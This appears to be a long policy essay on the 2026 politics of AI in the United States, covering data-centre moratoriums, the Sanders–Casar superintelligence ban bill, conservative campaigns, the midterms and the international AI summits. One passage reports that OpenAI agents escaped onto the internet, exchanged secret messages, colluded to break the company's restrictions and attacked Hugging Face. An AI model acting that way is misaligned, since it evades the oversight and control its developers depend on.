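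### A proposal near Syracuse

In Lysander, a town near Syracuse in New York State, a developer proposed a 300-megawatt data centre on a 120-acre site. The centre could have drawn power equal to about 3 per cent of New York City's peak demand. More than 350 residents came to the town board's meeting on 7 May 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute, and the board voted unanimously to ban new data centres for six months.

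The state legislature then passed a one-year pause for all of New York, reduced from a proposed three years. Garofalo and Adelson explain in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that Governor Kathy Hochul had been sceptical of the idea. On 14 July she nevertheless halted the construction of large data centres for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid. Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* that there was little to stop. Lysander's own ban was due to expire in early November, but the state's could delay the project until July 2027. The developer may still try again.

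Other fights have ended more decisively. The town council of Apex, North Carolina, passed a one-year moratorium, and the developer of a proposed 250-megawatt campus withdrew. Hendrix (2026) reports in *What to Do With a Data Center Pause* that opponents of a planned $7 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, warned that it would raise electricity rates and endanger the water supply. The site appears to be the one that Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) lists as Stargate Michigan, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Construction began on its first building in May 2026 and on its third in October.

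### Why people object

Heatmap let opponents of data centres explain their reasons in their own words and at any length. Masley reports that very few wrote anything connected with AI safety, and infers that most of the anger is about the buildings. Data Center Watch reached a similar view in its first report, listing utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space as common complaints. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who knocked on doors in northern Florida before the midterms, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Mother Jones republished the article as *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

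Bills and water can't fully explain the opposition. The Apex site had plenty of power and water because it was a few miles from a nuclear plant and its cooling reservoir, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, a blog post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats such land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life.

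David Krueger, who first proposed the 2023 extinction statement and now runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause in AI development itself. He cites polls in which Americans of all parties favour one. Those polls show that a pause is popular, but not that voters had it in mind when they limited data centres to 25 megawatts.

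Open answers have their own weakness, because people tend to write whatever comes to mind first. Residents also have a practical reason to talk about noise and water, because a town board can refuse a building on those grounds but has no power over how a company trains its models. The answers Heatmap collected are therefore good evidence of what people are campaigning for, but weaker evidence of everything they fear.

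### Whether the protests slow AI

Masley worries about advanced AI himself. In 2026 he argued, with much hesitation, that the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for safety. Besides the local motives, he points out that developers who lose in one county can usually find another. America has plenty of empty land, and he estimates that all the data centres of 2028 will together cover about as much ground as Disney World. Power is scarcer, but counties compete for the projects that others reject. He also notes that the big AI companies spend little on fighting the backlash, which suggests that it doesn't worry them much.

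Construction figures broadly support him. Cleanview, which uses satellite images to date building work, found that developers started building 38 gigawatts of capacity in the year to September 2026, twice as much as the year before. Starts fell by 28 per cent in the third quarter, from 11.7 to 8.4 gigawatts, but October was the second-biggest month on record. Nobody knows how much developers would have built without opposition, so the figures don't rule out an effect.

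Moving a project costs money even when it succeeds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a centre like Lysander's would lose over $1.5 billion. In the two-developer game, however, the loss falls on whichever developer happens to meet local resistance, cautious or not. Companies with approved sites may even gain, because they face less new competition.

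Masley also distinguishes training a model from serving it (running the finished model for users). He thinks that frontier training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbours, and that no local ban has yet stopped one. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, is less remote, and residents have fought its pollution. If limits fall mainly on serving, AI becomes slower and more expensive for the public while the most dangerous capabilities keep advancing. People would then have less direct experience of what the models can do. October's building starts are consistent with Masley's account, since more than a third of the capacity was in three huge buildings for Anthropic, for Oracle and OpenAI, and for Microsoft.

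The distinction may not hold if the shortage becomes severe. As Krueger notes, today's AI chips can either train a model or run one. A company with too few chips for its customers would have to take some from training or turn away customers whose payments help fund training. Companies can absorb a small shortage more easily, and local bans have so far caused a small one at most.

Masley also fears two harms that have little to do with speed. People who are angry at data centres often believe that AI is useless, which makes them unlikely to worry about it becoming too powerful. Opposition could also push companies to spread their computers across many small buildings or to build abroad, which would make it harder for American regulators to see where frontier training was happening.

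### From five hours to three weeks

Masley quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes developers build none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Masley thinks this is unrealistic, so he expects the actual delay to be even shorter.

Any such estimate also depends on the state's share of new capacity and on how much progress comes from extra computing power rather than better methods. That share varies enormously between states. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* puts Texas at 25 to 30 per cent of planned American capacity, and Cleanview finds that the nine states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause together hold 41 per cent. Suppose that Narayanan's figure applies to an average state, with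 2 per cent of new capacity, and that the delay grows in proportion to a state's share.

| Where a one-year ban applies | Share of new capacity | Delay if nothing moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An average state | 2% | 5 to 10 hours |
| Texas | 25–30% | about 3 to 6 days |
| The nine states | 41% | about 4 to 9 days |
| All fifty states | 100% | about 10 to 21 days |

The last row is simple addition: fifty times 5 hours is 250 hours, and fifty times 10 is 500.

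Adding up the delays from individual state bans gives the wrong total if developers can move projects to other states. Suppose that when one state bans data centres, developers build nine-tenths of the blocked capacity in other states. The ban then delays progress by only a tenth of Narayanan's figure, or half an hour to an hour, and fifty such delays add up to one or two days. But if all fifty states ban data centres at once, developers cannot build anywhere in the country, and the delay is the full 10 to 21 days. Each new ban leaves developers with one fewer state to build in, so the last few bans add far more delay than the first few.

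Even the estimate of a 10 to 21 day delay could be badly wrong for a national ban. A company that gets 2 per cent less new capacity than it expected can drop its least valuable work, but one that gets none may have to cut back the training of its next model. That would make the delay longer than simple addition suggests, while building abroad would shorten it. The length of the ban also matters. The United States has 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation. If a one-year ban spared those sites, companies would keep gaining capacity throughout the year and feel the shortage only later.

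We can therefore infer little from Narayanan's estimate about what a national moratorium would do, but it does show that campaigners worried about extinction can expect little from a victory in one state, even Texas.

### What a pause lets politicians claim

Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants strict rules for AI companies to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centres. He fears that voters would see the second as tougher. A politician who has backed a moratorium can claim to have acted on AI, and rules for frontier models may then look like an unnecessary second AI law. This would be policy substitution, though Masley says he is unsure about it.

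New York shows how it could happen. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, the state's law for frontier developers, in December 2025. Seven months later she became the first governor to impose a statewide pause on data centres. The pause can't have caused the earlier concession, but it gave her a reputation for firmness on AI and barely affected the companies that build frontier models, since they had almost no data centres in the state.

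The Texas election suggests the opposite. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres and ordered an audit. This didn't satisfy enough voters, and he lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to stop all approvals until the legislature had passed laws to protect Texans. Democrats did well in general that year, and Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence in September that the issue decides elections. Still, a CNBC poll of voters cited by Business Standard found that 56 per cent considered AI and data centres important in their choice, so one gesture from a politician may not settle the matter.

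In Congress, too, the data-centre moratorium hasn't yet displaced stronger proposals. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to the ballot results by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, the senator most associated with the moratorium, has also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The substitution Masley fears is more likely among politicians who join the cause because it is popular.

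### False claims and real grievances

Masley's remaining argument is against using false claims about water. People who warn that machines may overpower humanity are already asking others to believe something extraordinary, and he thinks they will lose their audience if they mislead people about simple facts. He also expects bad statistics to attract recruits who don't check arguments. As far as he knows, no AI safety group spreads such claims.

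This argument would hold even if all his predictions about effects were wrong, but it also rules out much less. A campaigner could accept it completely and still join residents who object to noise, tax breaks or secret contracts. Some complaints about water are also true. Tom's Hardware reports that one data centre project used 29 million gallons over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. That is roughly 64,000 gallons a day, well below the 100,000 that voters in one part of Kansas chose as the threshold for a "high-impact" centre.

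Residents also have their own claims, whether or not their campaign helps AI safety. In Memphis, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution from xAI's site and the lack of public oversight. Environmental campaigners like them have long demanded a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods. Garofalo and Adelson defend moratoriums as time for the public to decide whether data centres should get subsidies, how they should pay for extra power and water infrastructure, and who should approve their sites.

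Masley believes most communities would accept data centres if they knew the full costs and benefits. He may be right about the money, but people can reasonably value quiet or local control more than he does. Some developers have also made it hard for residents to learn the costs and benefits by requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

Correcting residents can easily sound contemptuous. After a public hearing in Nashville, a lawyer for the industry told reporters that the community was "reacting based on fear, not facts". Garofalo and Adelson call this the industry's favourite tactic. A safety advocate who corrects a figure about water may be right and still sound like that lawyer, especially if they have shown no interest in the town's electricity bills. Masley suggests speaking to people as intelligent friends who have got one question wrong.

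He still thinks the backlash is, at its best, a chance to invite many more people to think seriously about AI, and he sees plenty of room for safety advocates to form ties with its members. Hundreds of groups already meet, know their local officials and distrust the companies. The British message trial, in which environmental harm moved people to act more than any other theme, suggests that they are also easier to mobilise than an audience worried about extinction. It isn't known how many of their members would support rules for frontier models. Someone would have to raise the subject with them first, which a movement can't do if it avoids them on principle.

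### Proposals for a national moratorium

AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that if a state bans data centres, developers may go to a neighbouring state with weaker protections, and therefore sees an important role for the federal government. The environmental group Food & Water Watch wants a nationwide moratorium on all new data centres.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres on 25 March 2026. The two sponsors emphasised different reasons for it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for "the safety of humanity". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she opened with surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and data-centre construction, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces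 House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Severe risk is prominent in the bill's findings. Sanders, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 demand for a ban on superintelligence. It has a smaller place in the conditions for ending the moratorium. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that ensure:

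- federal approval of AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public
- new data centres that raise nobody's bills, do no environmental harm, take no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them

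The bill would do much more than the local measures. It would stop work already under way and upgrades to existing centres, so companies could not fill old buildings with better chips. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would cover most of the world at first.

Masley makes an exception for roughly this combination. He thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls, to limit China's ability to catch up, might be good policy, though he isn't sure. A national moratorium would address his point about projects moving and restrict every American developer at once.

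The proposal would still leave large gaps. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. Developers would need federal approval only to release products, so they could build a dangerous system and use it internally. Export controls could not stop another country from using chips it makes itself. Congress could also end the moratorium at any time by passing a law that met the popular conditions on utility bills and jobs but treated the one about humanity's future as a formality.

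In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The midterms brought the idea closer to the mainstream. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The week before, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had urged his party to take up a moratorium before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

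Hawley has also sponsored a milder bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would make data centres supply their own power so that households don't pay for it. This could satisfy many of the people who complain about electricity bills, but it would hardly slow AI. Several companies are already building gas plants on their sites because that is quicker than waiting for the grid, and the Carnegie Endowment's model suggests that getting power quickly matters more to them than its price.

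Krueger thinks even a national moratorium isn't enough, and governments should control the chips instead. He and 26 other researchers propose to stop making chips that can train AI and to build "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. This would reverse the pattern that worries Masley, since training would stop while the public kept its chatbots. But a data centre full of inference-only chips would need as much land as any other and could be just as noisy, so the people of Lysander would have no reason to welcome it.

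## Left-wing and right-wing campaigns in Washington in 2026

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon found common cause in opposing data centres. Sanders, a democratic socialist, has spent decades attacking billionaires on behalf of workers, and Bannon made his name on immigration and trade. By autumn 2026 both were also campaigning on AI's severe harms, although the dilution objection implies that people like them, who came to AI from other causes, would campaign on the popular harms and neglect the severe ones. Some people who fear extinction had begun to worry about a different problem, that AI safety would come to belong to one party and the other would oppose it on principle.

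### Sanders turns to extinction

In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On 25 February he told the Senate that the most profound technological revolution in world history was beginning (Congressional Record, 2026).

His next bills still drew heavily on his older concerns. In March he proposed the data-centre moratorium, with its conditions on jobs and electricity bills. In June he proposed a one-time tax that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), he estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund would share the gains from AI, but it might also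 make AI harder to slow down, because every voter would receive income that depended on AI.

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the incident at length. It says that more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also warns that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and complains that the leading companies have not kept their promises to stop if their systems became unsafe.

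The release calls the companies' owners "oligarchs", but it doesn't mention unemployment, wages or electricity bills. Neither does the one that Sanders and Casar issued with the finished bill three weeks later. Sanders came to AI through economic grievances, but his bill was almost entirely about severe risk. It's hard to tell how much the February meeting and the attack each contributed to this.

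Sanders kept the grievances, though. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an essay he wrote for The Atlantic that October, shows how he combined the two. He argued that the richest men in Silicon Valley are willing to let machines replace humanity. His evidence included Sam Altman's 2017 remark that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and Peter Thiel's hesitation when an interviewer asked whether he wanted humanity to survive.

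This makes extinction easy for Sanders's supporters to take seriously, because it presents extinction as another harm that billionaires would do to everyone else. But it describes only part of the danger. People who warn about loss of control mostly fear systems that would escape their makers, whatever those makers wanted. A reader of the essay might conclude that a superintelligence would be safe in public hands, but the bill bans superintelligence whoever builds it. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban.

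### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first column below comes from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the second from their later release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

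| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Could destroy or disempower humanity |

A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, ability or threat. The earlier wording could have covered products already on sale, since the best models of 2026 match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording is narrower, but someone would still have to decide which domains count. The threat test is harder to apply, because nobody can safely test a system by letting it try to disempower humanity.

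The bill's most far-reaching rule concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

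The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use, which the data-centre moratorium would leave alone.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the precursor rule would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. In their release, the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The rule covers systems that automate research, however fast they work, as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, and it is debatable whether doubling meets the second test. Reason also notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

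The criticism seems right about the bill's reach. The rule on deception alone could cover almost any modern chatbot. Casar would not regard all of that reach as a flaw, because he said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI. But the bill's name and most of its publicity are about AI that does not exist yet. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited the progressive think tank Data for Progress as finding that about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. Some of them might change their minds if the ban took away the AI assistant they use at work.

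The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Landes 
puts the threshold at 10^25 training operations in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a tenth of California's threshold in SB 53. Leicht had used the same figure as an example of a demand that goes out of date.

Developers would have to send the department their plans before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

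In the two-developer game, penalties this large would stop American companies from racing each other, but they would not bind a Chinese company. Casar answered that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow them too. He also said that the winner of the race crosses the finish line and falls off a cliff. If both governments believed that, each would expect to gain less from racing alone and could safely be cautious as long as the other was. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government that believes this will want to race whatever its rival does.

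The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current AI development.

### Humans First and the letter to Trump

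Conservatives had made their own demand four months earlier. In May 2026 Humans First, chaired by the veteran Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, led an open letter asking Trump to require safety tests for frontier models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon among the signatories, along with Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and dozens of pastors and regional activists from Trump's movement.

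The letter warns of threats to infrastructure, banks, elections, the armed forces and biological weapons defenses. It compares powerful models to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies can't handle or sell without government checks. It also objects that some companies have talked about selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. These risks are severe, but most involve people misusing AI. The Decoder does not list loss of control among the threats it reports from the letter.

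Some of the signatories already worked on AI safety, including Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. The pastors and activists who signed are better evidence that a conservative movement can take up severe risks. The signatories also made a specific request to one official, which is harder to satisfy with a gesture than a list of principles would be.

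In June, Trump signed an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Nothing published connects the order to the letter. If it was a response, it adopted the idea of checks before release but did not make them mandatory, so the developer most tempted to skip them still can.

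Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator whose interest in AI began with children's safety and Nashville's musicians, went further than the president. Her office's draft AI bill covers children's online safety and keeping minors away from AI companions. It also includes a mandatory evaluation programme for advanced AI, with penalties for refusing to take part. The draft is good evidence that a politician who starts with visible harms can later add rules for severe ones.

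### The argument against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted on an online forum in July 2026, argued that AI safety could lose its chance of bipartisan support through its own carelessness. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how she has attention to spare for it and will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

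The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since regulating computing power, licensing developers and signing treaties with rivals all require politics. It calls this kind of politics "load-bearing" and all other kinds "hobby politics", including views on immigration, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco. It argues that when one member voices such an opinion, the whole movement loses credibility with people who disagree.

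The essay's main example is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners had a universal message about saving the planet for our children. Industries that stood to lose money paid to present the issue as left-wing, and the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. Climate activists then took positions on many other subjects, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate came as a package with other causes. The essay concludes that support from both parties is unstable and needs constant work. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on unrelated issues, that their public figures keep their views on other causes private, and that the movement cultivate champions on both left and right.

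This argument's examples of hobby politics have nothing to do with AI, so it does not directly rule out a safety group campaigning on chatbots and children. It also can't mean that a champion must have only one cause, since every senator has dozens. By its standard, Sanders is a useful champion as long as someone comparable on the right supports the same measures.

One person replied that the left is the natural ally because it already wants to restrict AI, while the right mostly talks about beating China. This commenter thought safety advocates' dislike of the left had done damage, because people worried about extinction joined commercial laboratories to work on alignment and ended up helping them race. The commenter argued that if these people had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of the profit motive and worked against the companies from outside.

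The essay's writer answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. Someone who believes AI doesn't work has little reason to fear it becoming too powerful. The writer also named Republicans who had voiced concern, including Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene. The commenter pointed to left-wing authors who do mention human extinction, but a third person thought they were using it for rhetorical effect in complaints about culture.

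Sanders's bill, which came out two months later, counts against the claim that the left has to choose between calling AI a scam and fearing it, but it doesn't show how many of his supporters agree with him.

### How climate change became partisan

Another person replied that the climate comparison was too simple, because prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split almost evenly over climate action. The same person expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

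Research on American opinion supports some of the essay's account. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on global warming over that period. One commenter cited Greta Thunberg as an activist who drifted to other causes, but she didn't begin her school strike until 2018. Undisciplined activists of her generation therefore can't have started the divide, though they may have made it worse.

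*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found that news coverage of climate change carried far more messages from Democratic politicians than sceptical ones from Republicans, and argued that Republican voters had reacted against the Democrats they kept hearing. If that is right, an activist's opinions on zoning matter less than which politicians become most associated with the issue. This supports the essay's advice to find champions in both parties more than it supports its warning about hobby politics. It also suggests that Republican voters may react against concern about extinction now that Sanders has taken it up.

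Support from prominent politicians on both sides may not be enough either. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. He disowned it when he later ran for president.

### Signs of a party divide

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term already had a meaning. Trump had opposed strict AI rules long before September and had signed the order against state AI laws the previous December, so it would be wrong to blame Sanders for his position.

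Other conservatives disagreed about the danger itself. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) says Sanders has fallen for a sales pitch, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. It adds that truly autonomous AI is decades away, which is hard to believe after the attack on Hugging Face. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but objects to the remedy. It questions whether a government that loses billions on the post office could supervise frontier AI, and warns that a cabinet department could use its powers politically. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

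The Blaze column and Steinhauser's statement suggest a dispute about the size and powers of government, which supporters of a ban might reduce by changing the bill. For example, a bipartisan expert board might worry conservatives less than a cabinet secretary appointed by the president. People who expect a ban to sacrifice economic benefits would still object. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could bring medical advances and lower costs for families.

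The prediction about nationalists and internationalists has some support. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Sanders and Casar want treaties. But Steinhauser had also called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so the division does not follow party lines neatly.

The two campaigns also came together at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, Blackburn, Bannon and the head of the AFL-CIO among the scheduled speakers. In his speech, Sanders asked for a ban on superintelligence and recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached an arms agreement despite their differences. Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed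 up AI oversight bills. So the issue still had support in both parties by the autumn, though the most ambitious bill came from the left.

### The midterm elections

Sanders wanted AI to be an issue in November. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes him saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". The industry had been preparing for longer. Its political fund, Leading the Future, started 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to a progressive watchdog's figures in Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*. By August it had spent the most on these five candidates.

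| Candidate | Party | Leading the Future's spending | Primary result, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois | Democrat | Over $1 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois | Democrat | Over $1 million | Won |
| Ben McAdams, Utah | Democrat | Over $1 million | – |
| Ritchie Torres, New York | Democrat | Over $1 million | – |
| James Kingston, Georgia | Republican | Over $960,000 | Won |

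Four of the five are Democrats, so the fund was evidently trying to keep allies in both parties. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of either party who favour AI rules. Casar urged Democrats to refuse the industry's money. If they did and Republicans kept accepting it, the money could help make AI a partisan issue, much as the essay says fossil-fuel money did for climate change.

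Results were mixed in the races where AI was prominent. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future had singled out as a target, lost his primary in New York, but Doug Fiefia won his in Utah and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas. Local issues also helped decide each race, and in November so did a strong national vote for Democrats.

Surveys don't settle whether AI changed votes. The CNBC poll asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have called the combined issue important. People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. Landes warns against reading the local ballot measures as support for a superintelligence ban.

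Democrats won both chambers, and the sponsors had said their bill should be a priority if that happened. They will have to reintroduce it in January, because bills expire with the old Congress. Trump will still be president, and if he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate that is 67 votes if everyone votes, so even all 56 members on the Democratic side would need 11 Republicans to join them. A ban that only the left supports can't become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind.

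Casar seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and thought it might win Republican support. He had other popular issues to choose from. In August he had introduced a tax on AI companies to pay for jobs, and in September, as Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) reports, he accused the industry's leaders of trying to get rid of a huge number of jobs.

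For the new Congress, he instead put forward the part about losing control, which is the reverse of policy substitution. The narrow bill would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which the larger bill lacks. The wording of that definition would determine whether the bill stopped the leading companies' current research or only some future version of it.

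## The AI summits and global civil society

An American ban on superintelligence would not stop a developer in China, so people who want to end the race everywhere also need governments to agree with one another. Since 2023 governments have held four large summits on AI. The first concentrated on the risks of frontier AI, while the later ones also covered jobs, culture, the environment and economic growth. Over the same period the summits' final texts included less about severe risk, as critics who warn of dilution would expect. It is harder to establish whether the wider agenda caused this.

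### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | About 100 ministers, company heads, academics and civil-society representatives | Leaders by video; ministers, companies and some experts in person | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society from over 100 countries | Similar groups, with a large public exhibition |
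| Themes | Risks of frontier AI and joint action on them | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | People, planet and progress |
| Final text on severe risk | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Promises shared thresholds for severe risks | Praises the earlier summits' safety work but sets no thresholds | Calls for voluntary measures led by industry |
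| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | 27 countries and the EU, without China | 58 states, without the United States and Britain | More than 90 countries and international organisations |
| What followed | An international scientific report and a British AI Safety Institute | Safety frameworks from leading companies | Funding for public-interest AI | Companies choose their own measures |

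The British government deliberately kept the Bletchley summit small. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that forty industry bodies still attended, half of them American. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes both the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement that May, and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, a critic of the statement.

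The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers more than frontier risk. It calls fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" before it turns to the most capable models, where it is especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording about a B+ and noted that it does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction. So even the summit with the narrowest focus did not repeat the extinction statement. The summit also bound nobody to a particular rule, although the scientific report it commissioned from Yoshua Bengio now appears regularly.

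Ministers at the Seoul summit made the most specific promise about severe risk when they agreed to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of danger that a model should not reach without extra safeguards. One might be the point where a model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* (2024) says the work would cover biological and chemical weapons and AI's ability to evade human oversight, and that governments would discuss proposals at the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own safety frameworks.

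The thresholds did not appear in the Paris declaration. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) describes the declaration as anchored in human rights and sustainability. Outside the negotiations, more than 120 organisations issued the *Joint statement from civil society for the AI Action Summit* (2025), asking governments to keep AI within the planet's environmental limits.

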